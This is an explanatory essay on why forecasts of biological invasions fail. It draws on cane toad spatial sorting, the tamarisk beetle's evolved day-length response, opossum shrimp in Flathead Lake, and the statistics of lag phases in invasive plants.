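The standard theory of spread assumes that animals multiply while moving at random across uniform country. It predicts that the front advances at speed v = 2√(rD), where r is the growth rate per individual, as in the logistic equation, and D measures how widely individuals scatter. If r and D are constant, the speed is too. Urban, Phillips and colleagues (2008) note in *A Toad More Traveled* that this theory performed well for muskrats in Europe, sea otters in California and coypu in Britain. It failed for cane toads, which spread across the tropics at 1–15 km a year in the first decades but at 55–60 km a year by the time Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016) wrote *Constructing an Invasion Machine*.

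Part of the explanation is a process called spatial sorting. The toads that travel furthest each year reach new territory first, where their only mates are other toads that travelled as far. If their offspring inherit the tendency to travel, the next generation at the front will include some that go further still.

Suppose 100 toads start from one place and travel in the same direction. In a year, a quarter of them move 5 km, half move 10 km and a quarter move 15 km. They breed once a year with whichever toads are beside them. A quarter of the offspring travel 5 km a year less than their parents, half travel the same distance and a quarter travel 5 km more. After a year, the 25 toads at the front are all 15 km travellers, so their fastest offspring travel 20 km a year. The table compares this with a case in which distance is not inherited and every new generation has the original mix of travellers.

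| Year | Distance moved by the fastest toads at the front, if inherited | Position of the front, if inherited | Position of the front, if not inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 km | 15 km | 15 km |
| 2 | 20 km | 35 km | 30 km |
| 3 | 25 km | 60 km | 45 km |
| 4 | 30 km | 90 km | 60 km |

The front in this example accelerates only because fast toads meet and breed there, not because they survive better or have more young. Real toads inherit only part of their parents' tendency to move fast and do not all travel in the same direction, so the change took decades. Ordinary natural selection probably contributes too, since the first arrivals find uncrowded land and can multiply quickly.

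Radio-tracking shows that the toads came to travel farther as they spread across Australia. Hudson and colleagues report that toads in the long-occupied part of the Australian range move less than 10 m a night on average, while those at the front move more than 200 m. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 tracking studies of 650 toads in French Guiana, Hawaii and Australia. Toads in the native range and in Hawaii were mostly sedentary, and some populations averaged less than 10 m a day. Across tropical Australia, the average rose from about 20 m a day to 200 m. The data from French Guiana ruled out that toads had always been mobile and the older Australian populations had slowed down.

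Researchers used captive rearing to test whether the difference is inherited. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Reid's paradox revisited*, compared toads under common conditions and found that their tendency to disperse rose steadily with distance from where the invasion began. Phillips, Brown and Shine (2010), in *Evolutionarily accelerated invasions*, bred toads from several populations and found that the offspring of parents from the front dispersed faster than those of parents from the old range. Because the offspring had not grown up at the front, the climate there cannot explain the whole difference.

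Wild toads from the front travel more persistently than those from the old range. They move to a new shelter on most nights, go further when they move, and tend to keep to the same direction. However, they do not seem to be better sprinters. In *The accelerating anuran*, Hudson, Vidal-García and colleagues (2020) filmed wild-caught and captive-raised toads hopping. Wild females from the front reached higher top speeds than wild females from the old range, but among captive-raised females the order was reversed. In an earlier raceway experiment with 449 toads, those from the front were slower and reluctant to run.

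Kearney's model gave a reasonable estimate of how fast toads spread in the north-west, given the mobility of the toads of its own day, but it could not have predicted the increase in speed from the toads of 1935. The hopping trials and the radio-tracking both used toads from four populations spanning the invasion front, and hopping speed did not differ significantly between them. The evolved part of the toads' mobility entered the model through the fraction of the time that tracked toads moved, which was 3.84%. If that fraction were a twentieth as large, in line with the gap between 10 m and 200 m a night, the prediction would fall from 60–65 km a year to about 3 km, which is within the range observed in the early decades.

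Climate and landscape also affect speed. Urban and colleagues mapped the invasion from 1,911 dated records and found that toads spread faster in hot, low-lying regions with dense road networks and well-connected habitat. They concluded that favourable conditions, evolution or both could explain the acceleration in the north. In eastern Australia, toads were also spreading into land without toads, but Shine and colleagues found that those nearer the front did not move significantly farther each day. The southern front has advanced by less than 10 km a year. Cool nights limit how far toads there can move, and the front moved faster in unusually warm decades. Spatial sorting speeds up an invasion only where the environment lets the most mobile animals keep moving.

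### The forecasts against the toads' range in 2025–26

Toads crossed into Western Australia in 2009, according to Particle's *Can drying them out stop the cane toads invasion of WA*, and have since colonised most of the Kimberley, the state's far north, but not yet its south-western coast. Adding most of the Kimberley's more than 400,000 km² to the 1.2 million km² that toads held in 2007 gives a range of roughly 1.5 million km². *Cane Toads on Cowpats* had already put their range at about a quarter of the continent, or roughly 1.9 million km². Both figures are rough, but each is more than twice the native-range projection and below the 2 million km² that Urban and colleagues forecast. Their forecast and Kearney's both included toads in the north, so the north-western advance does not show which is more accurate.

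The toads' spread in the south would show which of the two forecasts is more accurate, but it is too slow to do so soon. In 2008, Kearney and colleagues put the southernmost established populations on the east coast at about 31°S, more than 700 km north of Victoria. The toads would need over 600 years to reach Victoria at 1.1 km a year, and about 70 at 10 km a year. Their physiology, which Kearney's model held constant, may change in that time. *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* reports that toads have recently invaded cold mountain regions of south-eastern Australia. *Physiological plasticity in a successful invader* found that only toads from cool climates adjust quickly to cold. Kearney and colleagues had also pointed out that the gradual southern limit might allow toads to evolve past it.

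Shorter-term forecasts for the north-west have been more useful to managers, although they have also been wrong. In November 2023, officials did not expect the front to reach the coastal town of Broome until the wet season of 2025–26, according to Andrews' *Cane toad discovered in Broome backyard years ahead of expert estimates*. The toad found in Broome may have travelled there by vehicle, which none of the range models includes. In July 2024, the WA Government's *Bold bid to stop southward advance of cane toads to the Pilbara* put the front less than 150 km from Broome. UA.News' *Western Australia to create waterless barrier against cane toads* later put it about 100 km away, or two more years of travel at 50 km a year, so the front itself appears to be running later than officials expected in 2023.

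Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026) reports a forecast that toads will invade the Pilbara, the next region to the south, by 2041 if nobody stops them, and could colonise three quarters of it. The state intends to prevent this with a barrier south of Broome, where managers will alter water points on six cattle stations covering 7,500 km² so that toads cannot reach the water. The plan relies on the limit that Kearney and colleagues found inland, where toads run out of water. Their model left out artificial water, which the barrier is meant to keep toads from using.

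## The tamarisk beetle that passed its predicted southern limit

In 2001, researchers released a leaf beetle in the western United States to control tamarisk, an invasive shrub. They expected the beetle's response to day length to keep it out of the south-western valleys where an endangered bird nests in tamarisk. This forecast treated the beetle's physiology as constant, as Kearney's did for the toad. But the response evolved, and the forecast failed within ten years. The beetle reached Mexico by 2019.

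### Choosing and testing the beetle

Tamarisk, or saltcedar, is a group of more than 50 species of shrubs and small trees native to Eurasia and Africa. By the late 1800s Americans were planting it as an ornamental and to control erosion. Dams and canals then reduced the floods that native cottonwoods and willows need to regenerate, and tamarisk replaced these trees along most rivers in the arid West. *Tamarix Biological Control in North America* (Gaffke, Dudley and colleagues, 2022), a history by researchers in the programme, reports that tamarisk covered about 1.5 million acres (607,000 hectares) by the middle of the twentieth century. It burns easily, drops salty litter and draws on shallow groundwater.

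The search for natural enemies began in the 1970s. Researchers identified more than 300 insects and other arthropods that appeared to feed only on the tamarisk family, completed host-range tests on three, and chose *Diorhabda carinulata*, a leaf beetle from Central Asia. Consistent with those tests, nobody had recorded the beetles feeding on any plant outside the tamarisk genus twenty years after the release. After stripping wild tamarisk, they sometimes move on to athel, an evergreen tamarisk that people grow for shade, but the athels usually recover.

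Researchers then tested the beetle in outdoor cages at ten sites in six states in 1998–99. They kept the trials away from places where the southwestern willow flycatcher, a small songbird, nested in tamarisk. The US government had listed the bird as endangered at about the time it approved the beetle for field release, and the programme's planners discussed the possible conflict at length before releasing any beetles. They intended to delay control near the nests so that managers could restore native trees there first.

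Open releases began in 2001. At one Nevada site, researchers started with 1,400 beetles, which had stripped about a hectare of tamarisk by 2002 and 100 hectares by 2003.

### A limit set by day length

The beetles survive the winter in diapause, a dormant state in which they do not breed, and they enter it as the days shorten. The critical day length is the one at which half of a population enters diapause. At about 44°N, where the original beetles came from, days shorten to that length in late summer, as winter approaches. Further south, summer days are shorter but the growing season is longer, so the beetles stop breeding while tamarisk still has months of growth ahead. They must then live on their reserves until spring, and many die.

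Bean, Dudley and Keller (2007), in *Seasonal Timing of Diapause Induction Limits the Effective Range of Diorhabda elongata*, measured this response under the beetle's earlier name. The critical day length in the field was about 14 hours 39 minutes, and half the population had entered diapause 13 days after the days became that short. South of 36°20′N, even midsummer days are shorter than this, so the beetles can produce only one generation a year. Between there and 38°N, the breeding season is very brief. The researchers predicted that south of 38°N early diapause would kill more beetles and leave the survivors poorly synchronized with their food. Earlier releases south of that line had failed, which supported the prediction.

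According to Gaffke and colleagues, the researchers assumed that natural selection would eventually let the beetles move south past the limit, but thought there would be time to restore the flycatcher's habitat first. An early estimate that the beetles would spread only 1–2 km a year also suggested there was plenty of time.

### The spread to Mexico

In 2006 the public works department of Washington County, Utah, moved beetles from an established site in the centre of the state to the upper Virgin River at St George. The town is at about 37°N, south of the predicted limit, and flycatchers nested in tamarisk nearby. By 2008 the beetles were stripping tamarisk over a wide area. Over the next four years they spread down the Virgin River to Lake Mead, where they appear to have met others that had come down the Colorado River. Genetic evidence suggests another route from Nevada. A forecast based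 on day length could not have accounted for a county moving beetles, but natural spread would probably have brought them to the lower Colorado anyway.

By 2018 the beetles had reached wildlife refuges between Needles, California, and Yuma, Arizona, and in 2019 they crossed the Colorado River delta in Mexico. St George is roughly 500 km from the border in a straight line, so they averaged nearly 40 km a year over 13 years. At the rate estimated early on, they would have spread 13–26 km in that time.

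Food supply, rather than evolution, explains most of the error in the predicted speed of spread. Where food is plentiful, swarms of beetles move only 1–30 m at a time, so the first colonies spread slowly. When they run out of leaves, they may travel from several kilometres to more than 100 km in a year, and a scent that the males release helps them regroup after a long flight. The beetles therefore spread fastest after they have done the most damage to the tamarisk, and observers of a new colony would not yet have seen this faster spread.

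### How the critical day length changed

Bean, Dalin and Dudley (2012), in *Evolution of critical day length for diapause induction enables range expansion*, tested whether the beetles had changed. They sampled four North American sites seven years after the first release and found that the critical day length had fallen and now varied gradually from north to south. At one site the beetles bred for 16 more days a year.

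In a later study, Bean, Dudley and Dalin (2014), in *Tamarisk biocontrol*, exposed developing beetles from several latitudes to the same range of day lengths and temperatures. Beetles from Delta, Utah (39.5°N) still had a critical day length of about 14.6 hours, close to the original value, at every temperature from 20°C to 30°C. Those from 36.5°N had a critical day length of 14.28 hours at 30°C. Because the beetles developed under the same conditions, the difference was probably inherited. *Phenology and abundance of Northern Tamarisk Beetle, Diorhabda carinulata* (2018) reports a larger decline on the San Juan and Colorado rivers in 2011–12, where the critical day length was 33–47 minutes shorter than in comparison populations.

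Day length changes very little from one day to the next around midsummer, so a 22-minute drop in the critical day length can add many days to the breeding season. The table gives the approximate number of days each year that are longer than the original critical day length, and the number that are longer than the one measured at 36.5°N, both calculated from sunrise and sunset times. Breeding starts and stops about 13 days after day length crosses the critical value, so these figures also approximate the length of the breeding season.

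| Latitude | Longest day | Days over 14 h 39 min | Days over 14 h 17 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44°N (near the beetles' original home) | 15 h 29 min | 80 | 98 |
| 40°N | 15 h 01 min | 55 | 81 |
| 38°N | 14 h 48 min | 37 | 70 |
| 37°N (St George) | 14 h 43 min | 24 | 65 |
| 34°N | 14 h 25 min | 0 | 38 |

With the shorter critical day length, beetles at 34°N have about as long to breed as the original beetles had at 38°N. This would move the predicted limit some 450 km south. The estimate is rough because researchers measured the shorter day length at a single high temperature. Yuma, at about 33°N, is south of even the revised limit. The critical day length there may have fallen further, or the beetles may be able to persist with little more than one generation a year.

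Selection for a shorter critical day length would have been strong in the south. A beetle that stopped breeding in early July left fewer offspring than one that continued for another two weeks, and it had to survive longer without feeding. In 2014, Bean and colleagues reported that even after the critical day length shortened, beetles on the Virgin and lower Colorado rivers still entered diapause in late July to mid-August, three months before tamarisk lost its leaves. They gave this as one reason the southward advance had slowed near the 36th parallel.

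The researchers had therefore identified which trait would change and why, but not how quickly. They already had some evidence that it could evolve, because related beetles from further south enter diapause at shorter day lengths. Dalin, Bean and colleagues (2010) found in *Seasonal Adaptations to Day Length in Ecotypes of Diorhabda spp* that these southern beetles produced up to four generations at sites south of 38°N, while northern ones produced one or two. Breeding caged beetles for several generations under southern day lengths might have helped the researchers estimate how quickly the trait would change before the county moved any beetles to St George.

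Other traits have changed less. In *Evolution of reproductive life‐history and dispersal traits during the range expansion*, Clark, Bitume and colleagues (2022) compared laboratory descendants of beetles collected from four original release sites and four sites at the southern edge. Females from the edge were about 7% heavier. They also laid about one more egg on their first day of laying and started slightly earlier, although both differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers then attached 590 males to flight mills, rotating arms that record how far a tethered insect flies. Unmated males from the edge were more likely to take off than those from the original sites (93% against 84%), but they flew no faster, and the difference in distance was not statistically significant. This is a much smaller change than in the cane toads. Clark and colleagues suggest that the beetles'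 poor match to southern day lengths slowed the advance and weakened spatial sorting.

### Releases that failed or collapsed

Tamarisk beetles established a population on the Virgin River, but most releases in the western United States failed to establish one. Pratt, Herr and colleagues (2019) report in *Release, establishment and realised geographic distribution of Diorhabda carinulata and D. elongata* that researchers released more than 14,000 beetles at four Californian locations between 1999 and 2002. UC IPM, the University of California's pest-management programme, describes the one surviving population from those releases, in the Owens Valley, as extremely sparse.

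Many Californian sites contain the Mediterranean tamarisk *Tamarix parviflora*. In the laboratory, the beetles fed and laid eggs on it so readily that researchers used it to rear them, but in the field they mostly avoid it. At other sites, ants ate the young beetles. At one site in Wyoming, the beetles established only after researchers released 27,000 adults. Evolution did not rescue every population. In 2012, UC Santa Barbara's *Tamarisk Biocontrol Efforts Get Evolutionary Boost* reported that beetles on the Arkansas River in eastern Colorado had begun to stay active until mid-August instead of late July, and Bean described this as the first success there. Ten years later, Gaffke and colleagues wrote that the beetles had failed to become well established in that part of the state.

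To control tamarisk in the south, researchers released about 1.1 million adults of three related beetle species in west Texas between 2003 and 2013. These species came from the Mediterranean region and western Asia and had shorter critical day lengths. They removed 75–96% of the tamarisk canopy along 600 km of the Rio Grande, but populations large enough to do this lasted only three or four years, and the tamarisk grew back. By 2016, two of the three species survived in Texas and Oklahoma only in a few small populations.

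Nobody knows why they collapsed. The beetles may have interbred and produced less fit hybrid offspring. When the programme chose them, researchers thought they were local forms of a single species, and taxonomists separated them only in 2009. In *Hybridization and range expansion in tamarisk beetles* (2021), Stahlke, Bitume and colleagues analysed the DNA of 566 beetles and confirmed that all three species hybridise in the wild, although a survey of their native ranges had found no hybrids. Sites with hybrids had more genetic diversity, which might help the beetles adapt, so hybridisation is not clearly to blame. The northern beetle crosses poorly with the others, and its spread to Mexico did not depend on them.

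### The dispute over the flycatcher

In one widely publicised case, beetles stripped the leaves from a tamarisk in which a flycatcher had nested, and the chicks overheated and died before they could leave the nest. Paxton and colleagues suggested in 2011 that leaf loss might also expose nests to predators and lead birds to abandon them. In 2009 two environmental groups, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Maricopa Audubon Society, sued the US Department of Agriculture and the Fish and Wildlife Service over the movement of beetles into nesting areas. In 2010 the department revoked all permits for carrying the beetles between states or keeping them in culture, and threatened violators with a $250,000 fine.

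The biocontrol researchers argue that tamarisk harms the flycatcher more than the beetle does. Tamarisk replaced the native trees in which flycatchers had nested, and the fires it fuels destroy nesting territories. Flycatchers returning to the Virgin River have switched to native trees where these were available. Gaffke and colleagues judge that the beetle's overall effect on the bird may be modest, and smaller than the effects of drought, reduced river flow and fire. They have a stake in the programme, and switching trees helps the birds only where native trees are still growing or managers plant them. Along parts of the lower Virgin River, few native trees remain to supply seed.

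The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what happens between the loss of the tamarisk and the return of other trees. The original plan was to restore those other trees before the beetles arrived, but in some places the beetles spread too quickly for that. Ending the permits had little effect on the spread, because the beetles were already moving south without help, but it stopped researchers from testing southern beetles in eastern Colorado, far from any tamarisk where flycatchers were known to nest.

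A court later ordered the Department of Agriculture to help restore habitat for endangered species, but by 2022 the department had not adopted the restoration method that the biocontrol researchers recommended. *Long-Term Monitoring Following Tamarix spp. Biological Control Suggests Variable Success* (McIsaac, 2026) still described the flycatcher as endangered and interstate transport of beetles as discontinued. California's programme has continued by moving beetles collected within the state.

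McIsaac also returned in 2023 to 190 tamarisks at seven Colorado sites that earlier researchers had begun measuring in 2006 or 2008. The trees had shrunk at four sites and grown at one. Not counting five that people had killed or removed, 31 had died, or about 16%, well below the average of more than 30% that Gaffke and colleagues give for western Colorado. There were no untreated trees for comparison, so McIsaac could not separate the beetles' effect from those of drought or flooding. After fifteen or more years of beetles at these sites, the cover of both native and introduced plants beneath the trees had declined.

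## Opossum shrimp in Flathead Lake and a trout that stayed rare for eighty years

The forecast for the tamarisk beetle failed because the beetle changed. Fishery managers in western North America made a different mistake in the 1960s and 1970s. They stocked other lakes with opossum shrimp to feed salmon, copying a success from a lake that turned out to be unusual. In Flathead Lake, Montana, the salmon collapsed within six years of the shrimp's arrival, and a predatory trout that had been scarce for eighty years became dominant.

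### The success in Kootenay Lake

Opossum shrimp are cold-water crustaceans 1–2 cm long, native to a limited number of deep lakes in North America and Sweden. Spencer, McClelland and Stanford (1991) recount in *Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement* that biologists put them into Kootenay Lake, British Columbia, in 1949 to improve the rainbow trout fishing. Instead, the kokanee, a landlocked form of sockeye salmon, began to grow much faster and larger. This result was unexpected but welcome, as with the prickly-pear moth. Managers then stocked more than 100 other lakes in the north-western United States and Canada, mostly to benefit the kokanee.

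They reasoned that kokanee would eat the shrimp, so more shrimp would mean more kokanee. But kokanee hunt by sight, usually in the top 30 m of water, and feed most around dawn and dusk. The shrimp spend the day on or near the bottom, below 30 m, and rise only at night, so in most deep lakes the fish have little chance to catch them. In Kootenay Lake, however, upwelling currents carried shrimp from the deep centre into a shallow bay, where they had no deep water to hide in by day.

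The shrimp also eat the same food as kokanee. Kokanee live on zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in open water, and mainly on water fleas, which the shrimp also prefer because water fleas swim slowly and are easy to catch. Where kokanee cannot reach the shrimp, stocking a lake with shrimp gives the kokanee a competitor without giving them more food. Spencer and colleagues report that introductions into Lake Tahoe, Lake Pend Oreille in Idaho, Lake Granby in Colorado and many other lakes brought the kokanee few lasting benefits, if any. Even in Kootenay Lake the gains lasted only about two decades. Kokanee declined there in the 1970s, apparently because fewer nutrients were entering the lake and a large new dam upstream trapped some of those that remained.

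### The collapse in Flathead Lake

Managers introduced kokanee to Flathead Lake in 1916, and the fish replaced the native cutthroat trout as the main catch. Montana's fisheries department later put opossum shrimp into lakes upstream. Spencer and colleagues list three lakes, stocked between 1968 and 1975, while Ellis (2012), in *Long-Term Effects of Nonnative Species Introductions to Flathead Lake, Montana*, counts five between 1968 and 1976. The shrimp drifted downstream and appeared in Flathead Lake in 1981. Their density reached 49 per square metre by 1985 and peaked at about 125 a year later.

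In the years before the collapse, most of the young kokanee came from McDonald Creek, a four-kilometre stream in Glacier National Park, 100 km upstream of the lake. Bald eagles gathered there each autumn to eat the spawning fish. Spencer and colleagues give these figures for the lake and the creek:

| Measure | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Water fleas per litre of lake water, yearly average | 2.8 (1972–73) | 0.35 (1988) |
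| Spawning kokanee in McDonald Creek, peak count | 26,000–118,000 a year (1979–85) | 330 (1987), 50 (1989) |
| Kokanee caught by anglers | often over 100,000 a year | under 6,000 (1987), none reported (1988–89) |
| Bald eagles at the creek, peak count | 639 (1981) | 25 (1989) |
| Visitors to the eagle-viewing area | 46,500 (1983) | under 1,000 (1989) |

The water-flea figures compare one year before the shrimp arrived with one year after, 15 years apart. Better evidence that the shrimp were responsible came after 1986, when their numbers fell. Two kinds of water flea that had vanished from the samples reappeared in 1988 and 1989.

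Local newspapers suggested that the eagles had moved to two reservoirs where kokanee were increasing. The researchers could check this because they had put wing markers on 121 eagles and radio transmitters on 66 since 1977. Observers at one reservoir saw at most one marked eagle a year, both before and after the collapse, and nobody reported any at the other. Several hundred eagles still passed McDonald Creek each autumn, but they moved south quickly. Grizzly bears, some of which had delayed hibernation to fish there, also became much scarcer along the creek.

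Dams and fishing are other possible explanations for the loss of the kokanee salmon. Two hydroelectric dams, completed in 1938 and 1952, changed water levels and dried out spawning beds in the river and along the lakeshore, which killed eggs. Anglers often took half or more of the adult fish in a year. Spencer and colleagues reply that the fishery survived more than 35 years of dams and fishing, then collapsed within a few years of the shrimp's arrival. They add that McDonald Creek, which the dams did not disturb, supplied most of the 9 million or more young fish each year. This is a good argument that dams and fishing were not enough by themselves to cause the collapse, though it does not show that a lightly fished population would have collapsed as fast.

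### What the managers could have known

Much of the information that would have corrected the forecast was available before the last releases. In 1960 Beeton described the shrimp's daily migration in Lakes Huron and Michigan. Finnell and Reed published a study of the kokanee's daily vertical movements in Granby Reservoir in 1969, and Northcote's 1972 paper on Kootenay Lake explained the role of the shallow bay. In 1975 Richards, Goldman and colleagues reported the decline of a major water flea in Lake Tahoe under the title "Where have all the daphnia gone?"

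The managers of 1968 could therefore have known that the shrimp spend the day at the bottom, but they had no published explanation of why Kootenay Lake was different. One was available by the time the state stocked Swan Lake in 1975. Stopping the introductions then might not have saved Flathead Lake, because the shrimp were already in two lakes that drain into it.

These papers would also have supported only part of the right forecast. They implied that the shrimp would not feed the kokanee and might compete with them, but they did not cover lake trout, which may have mattered more.

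### Competition, predation and algae

Spencer and colleagues blamed the collapse mainly on competition for water fleas, but suspected that lake trout, large predators that managers had introduced in 1905, had contributed. Lake trout had stayed at low density because their young live near the bottom, where there was very little for them to eat. Shrimp resting there by day gave the young trout a plentiful new food. Once lake trout reach about 60 cm, they live mainly on other fish.

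Twenty years later, Ellis, Stanford and colleagues (2011), in *Long-term effects of a trophic cascade in a large lake ecosystem*, traced the lake's changes over more than a century. Ellis writes that, based on calculations of the fishes' energy needs, predation by the growing lake trout population best explains the collapse. The timing doesn't perfectly fit either account. Kokanee spawn at three or four years old, so a food shortage affecting only the young would have taken longer to reduce the spawning run, although adults eat water fleas too. Young trout that had grown up on shrimp also needed time to get large enough to live on fish. Both food shortage and predation may have contributed.

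Spencer and colleagues correctly predicted in 1991 that fish feeding near the bottom would replace the kokanee. They also expected shrimp numbers to keep cycling and thought the kokanee might recover slightly. Instead the kokanee disappeared and the shrimp settled at around 40 per square metre, according to Ellis's dissertation, *Alternate States in a Large Oligotrophic Lake*. She also found that native trout and their relatives had declined by 80%. The bull trout, formerly the lake's top predator, is legally a threatened species. In 2013, according to the Flathead Beacon's *A ‘Story of Invasions’*, the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes proposed cutting the number of lake trout by up to 75%. State biologists objected that the bull trout were stable and that anglers valued the lake trout.

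The studies also disagree about the algae. Water fleas eat algae, so algae should increase when shrimp eat the water fleas. Spencer and colleagues found that algal production had risen only slightly since 1978, and concluded from experiments that extra nutrients were the cause. Ellis reports that production jumped by 21% when the shrimp peaked and has not fallen since. In her dissertation she found a single step, with no trend before or after it, which is hard to explain by a gradual build-up of nutrients. Stanford co-wrote both the 1991 and the 2011 papers, so he appears to have changed his mind as the record grew longer.

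Production is the rate at which algae make new organic matter, and it can rise while grazers keep the number of algae down. In the dissertation, chlorophyll, a measure of the amount of algae, declined as plant-eating zooplankton increased after the shrimp arrived. Ellis argues that heavier grazing explains why each unit of chlorophyll now produces more. Yet the Flathead Lake Biological Station, where she did this work, tells the public that the amount of algae increased because the shrimp ate the grazers. A simple food chain model would predict that increase, but the dissertation's measurements contradict it.

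### Why a rare species may not stay rare

An introduced species' lag phase is the period in which it stays rare or local before it spreads. A biologist who assessed the lake trout in 1980 would have had 75 years of evidence that it did little harm to the kokanee. In terms of the logistic equation, the trout may have been close to their carrying capacity, *K*, which was low until the shrimp gave their young more food.

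Some lags are only apparent. Suppose ten plants escape from a garden and their number grows by 15% every year:

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 10 | 40 | 164 | 662 | 2,679 | 10,837 | 43,840 | 177,357 |

A graph of these numbers looks flat for about forty years and then rises steeply, although the population quadruples every decade. If nobody notices the plant until there are 10,000 of them, it will seem to have been dormant for half a century. *Projecting global shifts in the invasive potential of Bidens pilosa L* (2025) describes a weed that increased gradually for 25 years after reaching a new continent, then massively after about 75 years. Steady exponential growth could produce the same pattern.

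Other lags are real, in the sense that the growth rate itself is low at first. One cause is the Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when there are few of them, for example because they cannot find mates. A simple version, for a population far below its carrying capacity, is:

dN/dt = rN(1 − A/N)

A is the number below which the population shrinks. If r is 0.15 a year and A is 100, a population of 90 dies out, one of 110 grows by about 1.4% a year, and one of 1,000 grows by 13.5%. A population of 110 takes 46 years to reach 10,000, compared with 30 years without the effect. Small populations are also easy to miss. *Individual-Based Modeling Approach to Assessment of the Impacts of Landscape Complexity*, a simulation of the Mediterranean fruit fly, describes tiny founding groups that stay undetected and close to extinction until something, such as a temporary drop in natural enemies,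 lets them grow.

Genetic change can also end a lag. The first arrivals may lack the traits they need and spread only after selection favours a rare or new variant, as it favoured tamarisk beetles that kept breeding later in the summer. *From trickle to flood*, a paper on fruit flies in California, adds that some species may need several introductions to supply enough variation for selection. It cites lags of several decades in the melon fly in Africa and the cherry fruit fly in Europe.

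An introduced species may also fail to spread because it lacks a partner. Gardeners in south Florida planted about 60 foreign kinds of fig. A fig tree generally needs its own species of wasp to pollinate it, so for decades the trees produced no viable seed and could not spread. Then the wasps that pollinate three of them arrived, and those three began to seed themselves in the wild, as Nadel, Frank and Knight described in 1992. Anyone who knew fig biology could have predicted that the trees were harmless only while the wasps were absent. The lake trout's dependence on food for its young was harder to see, because nobody can tell from a fish's scarcity alone which shortage is limiting it. *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk* (2024) suggests that microbes acquired from native species could also end a lag.

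Finally, the climate may improve, or the species may reach a place that suits it better. Ingo Kowarik, a German ecologist who studied woody plants in Brandenburg, noted that many of the species with long lags in Europe came from warmer regions and may have spread recently because parts of Europe had warmed. In 2024 Robeck, Essl and colleagues, in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, compared the climates where 553 plant species grew during and after their lags. The average climate differed significantly between the two periods for 81% of the species. The researchers suggest that many species start in marginal places and spread quickly when they reach better ones.

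Some of this shift may come from sparse early records, which cover only part of the climates a plant occupies. Consistent with this, the shifts were smaller for species with more records from the lag. To test this explanation, the researchers split the records of 1,849 species without a lag into an earlier and a later part, as if there had been one. The climates of the two parts differed less than they did for species with real lags, so sparse sampling does not seem to explain the whole shift.

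### How researchers detect a lag

Most of the evidence comes from herbaria, collections of dried plants labelled with where and when they were collected. Early researchers plotted the cumulative number of specimens against time and looked for a bend, but this could lead them to mistake the slow start of an ordinary exponential or logistic curve for a lag. *Lag phases in alien plant invasions* (2010) introduced a way to distinguish real lags from these artefacts by fitting a line to the supposed lag and a different growth curve to the period after it.

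Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens (2015), in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, argued that methods of this kind still made inappropriate assumptions. One problem is that each cumulative total contains all the earlier ones, so the points on the graph are not independent, as the statistics require. They proposed using the number of specimens collected each year instead. Robeck and colleagues developed this approach, and with a single bend the model amounts to:

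ln(μ) = a + cE + b₁t + b₂ × max(0, t − k)

Here μ is the expected number of specimens of the species in year t, and E is the total number of alien plant specimens collected that year. The term with E corrects for collecting effort. If specimens of a plant rise from 2 to 20 a year while the total rises from 100 to 1,000, the plant has not become more common relative to the others. The slope of the line is b₁ before year k and b₁ + b₂ after it. Because the model uses logarithms, constant exponential growth gives a straight line, and a change in the growth rate gives a bend. A computer tries different numbers and positions of bends and keeps the version that best balances accuracy against simplicity. The researchers counted a species as having had a lag if its line had at least one bend and rose after the first.

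### How common lags are and how long they last

Kowarik's 1995 estimates are among the longest. For 184 woody species in Brandenburg, the average time between first planting and the start of spread was 147 years, or 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs. Larkin (2011), in *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, used the 2010 method on herbarium records from Wisconsin and the Chicago region. He found lags in 77% of 257 data sets, each covering one species in one region, with an average of 47 years and a range of 3–140. He chose species already considered invasive or potentially invasive, which may have raised the proportion.

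Robeck and colleagues used the stricter method to analyse 5,711 data sets from nine regions, including Australia, Japan, South Africa and the United States. They found lags in 35% of the data sets, averaging about 40 years. The sycamore in Britain had the longest lag. Collectors first recorded it in 1613, and it took 320 years to start expanding.

These estimates measure different things. Kowarik counted from when a species was first cultivated, whereas a herbarium lag starts with the first specimen. Larkin points out that a plant may grow unnoticed for years before anyone collects it, so his lags are minimum values. He considers the seven-year lag for Siberian elm in northern Wisconsin implausible for a long-lived tree. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* makes the opposite criticism of studies that time how long a plant takes to establish itself in the wild, since collecting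 the first wild specimen late makes the lag look longer. Its experimental plantings in Hawaii gave lags about a tenth as long as earlier reports. Plants there can grow all year, and the researchers planted them beside natural vegetation, while a tree in a city garden may be far from anywhere it could spread.

Spread is slow even without a lag. Williamson and colleagues (2009) estimated that alien plants take about 140 to 170 years to occupy their full range in Germany and the Czech Republic, according to slides from UFZ, a German environmental research centre. For Britain, one statistical method gives 177 years and another gives 351.

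Such delays create what ecologists call an invasion debt, future invasions that past introductions have already made likely. In 2011 Essl and colleagues compared the numbers of alien species in 28 European countries with measures of each country's economy and population. The measures for 1900 explained today's numbers better than those for 2000. If the delay is that long, much of the effect of recent trade is still to come. However, many countries that were rich and crowded in 1900 still are, so the influence of past conditions is hard to separate from that of recent ones. *Ancient and recent alien species in temperate forests* (2012) considers whether forests in eastern Austria contain few invaders because they resist them or because invasions of forests take a very long time.

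### What a harmless record is worth

A species' record of doing no harm is evidence only about the conditions it was living in. Lake trout were harmless in Flathead Lake for eighty years without opossum shrimp, and even a longer record under those conditions would not have shown what they would do once the shrimp were there.

Even when conditions stay the same, the value of a record of no spread depends on how long lags usually last. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 introduced species will eventually spread, so a species picked at random has a 10% chance of doing so. In Robeck's figures, about 35% of cases have a lag, and the median lag, averaged over the regions, is 34 years. At those rates, 65 of the 100 would have spread without a lag after 34 years, and about half of the other 35 would still be waiting. About 17 of the 917 species that had not spread would then be future invaders, or about 2%,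 a fifth of the original risk. If lags were more like those of Kowarik's woody plants, and only ten of the 100 had started to spread by then, 90 of the 990 remaining species would be future invaders, or 9%, barely below the original 10%.

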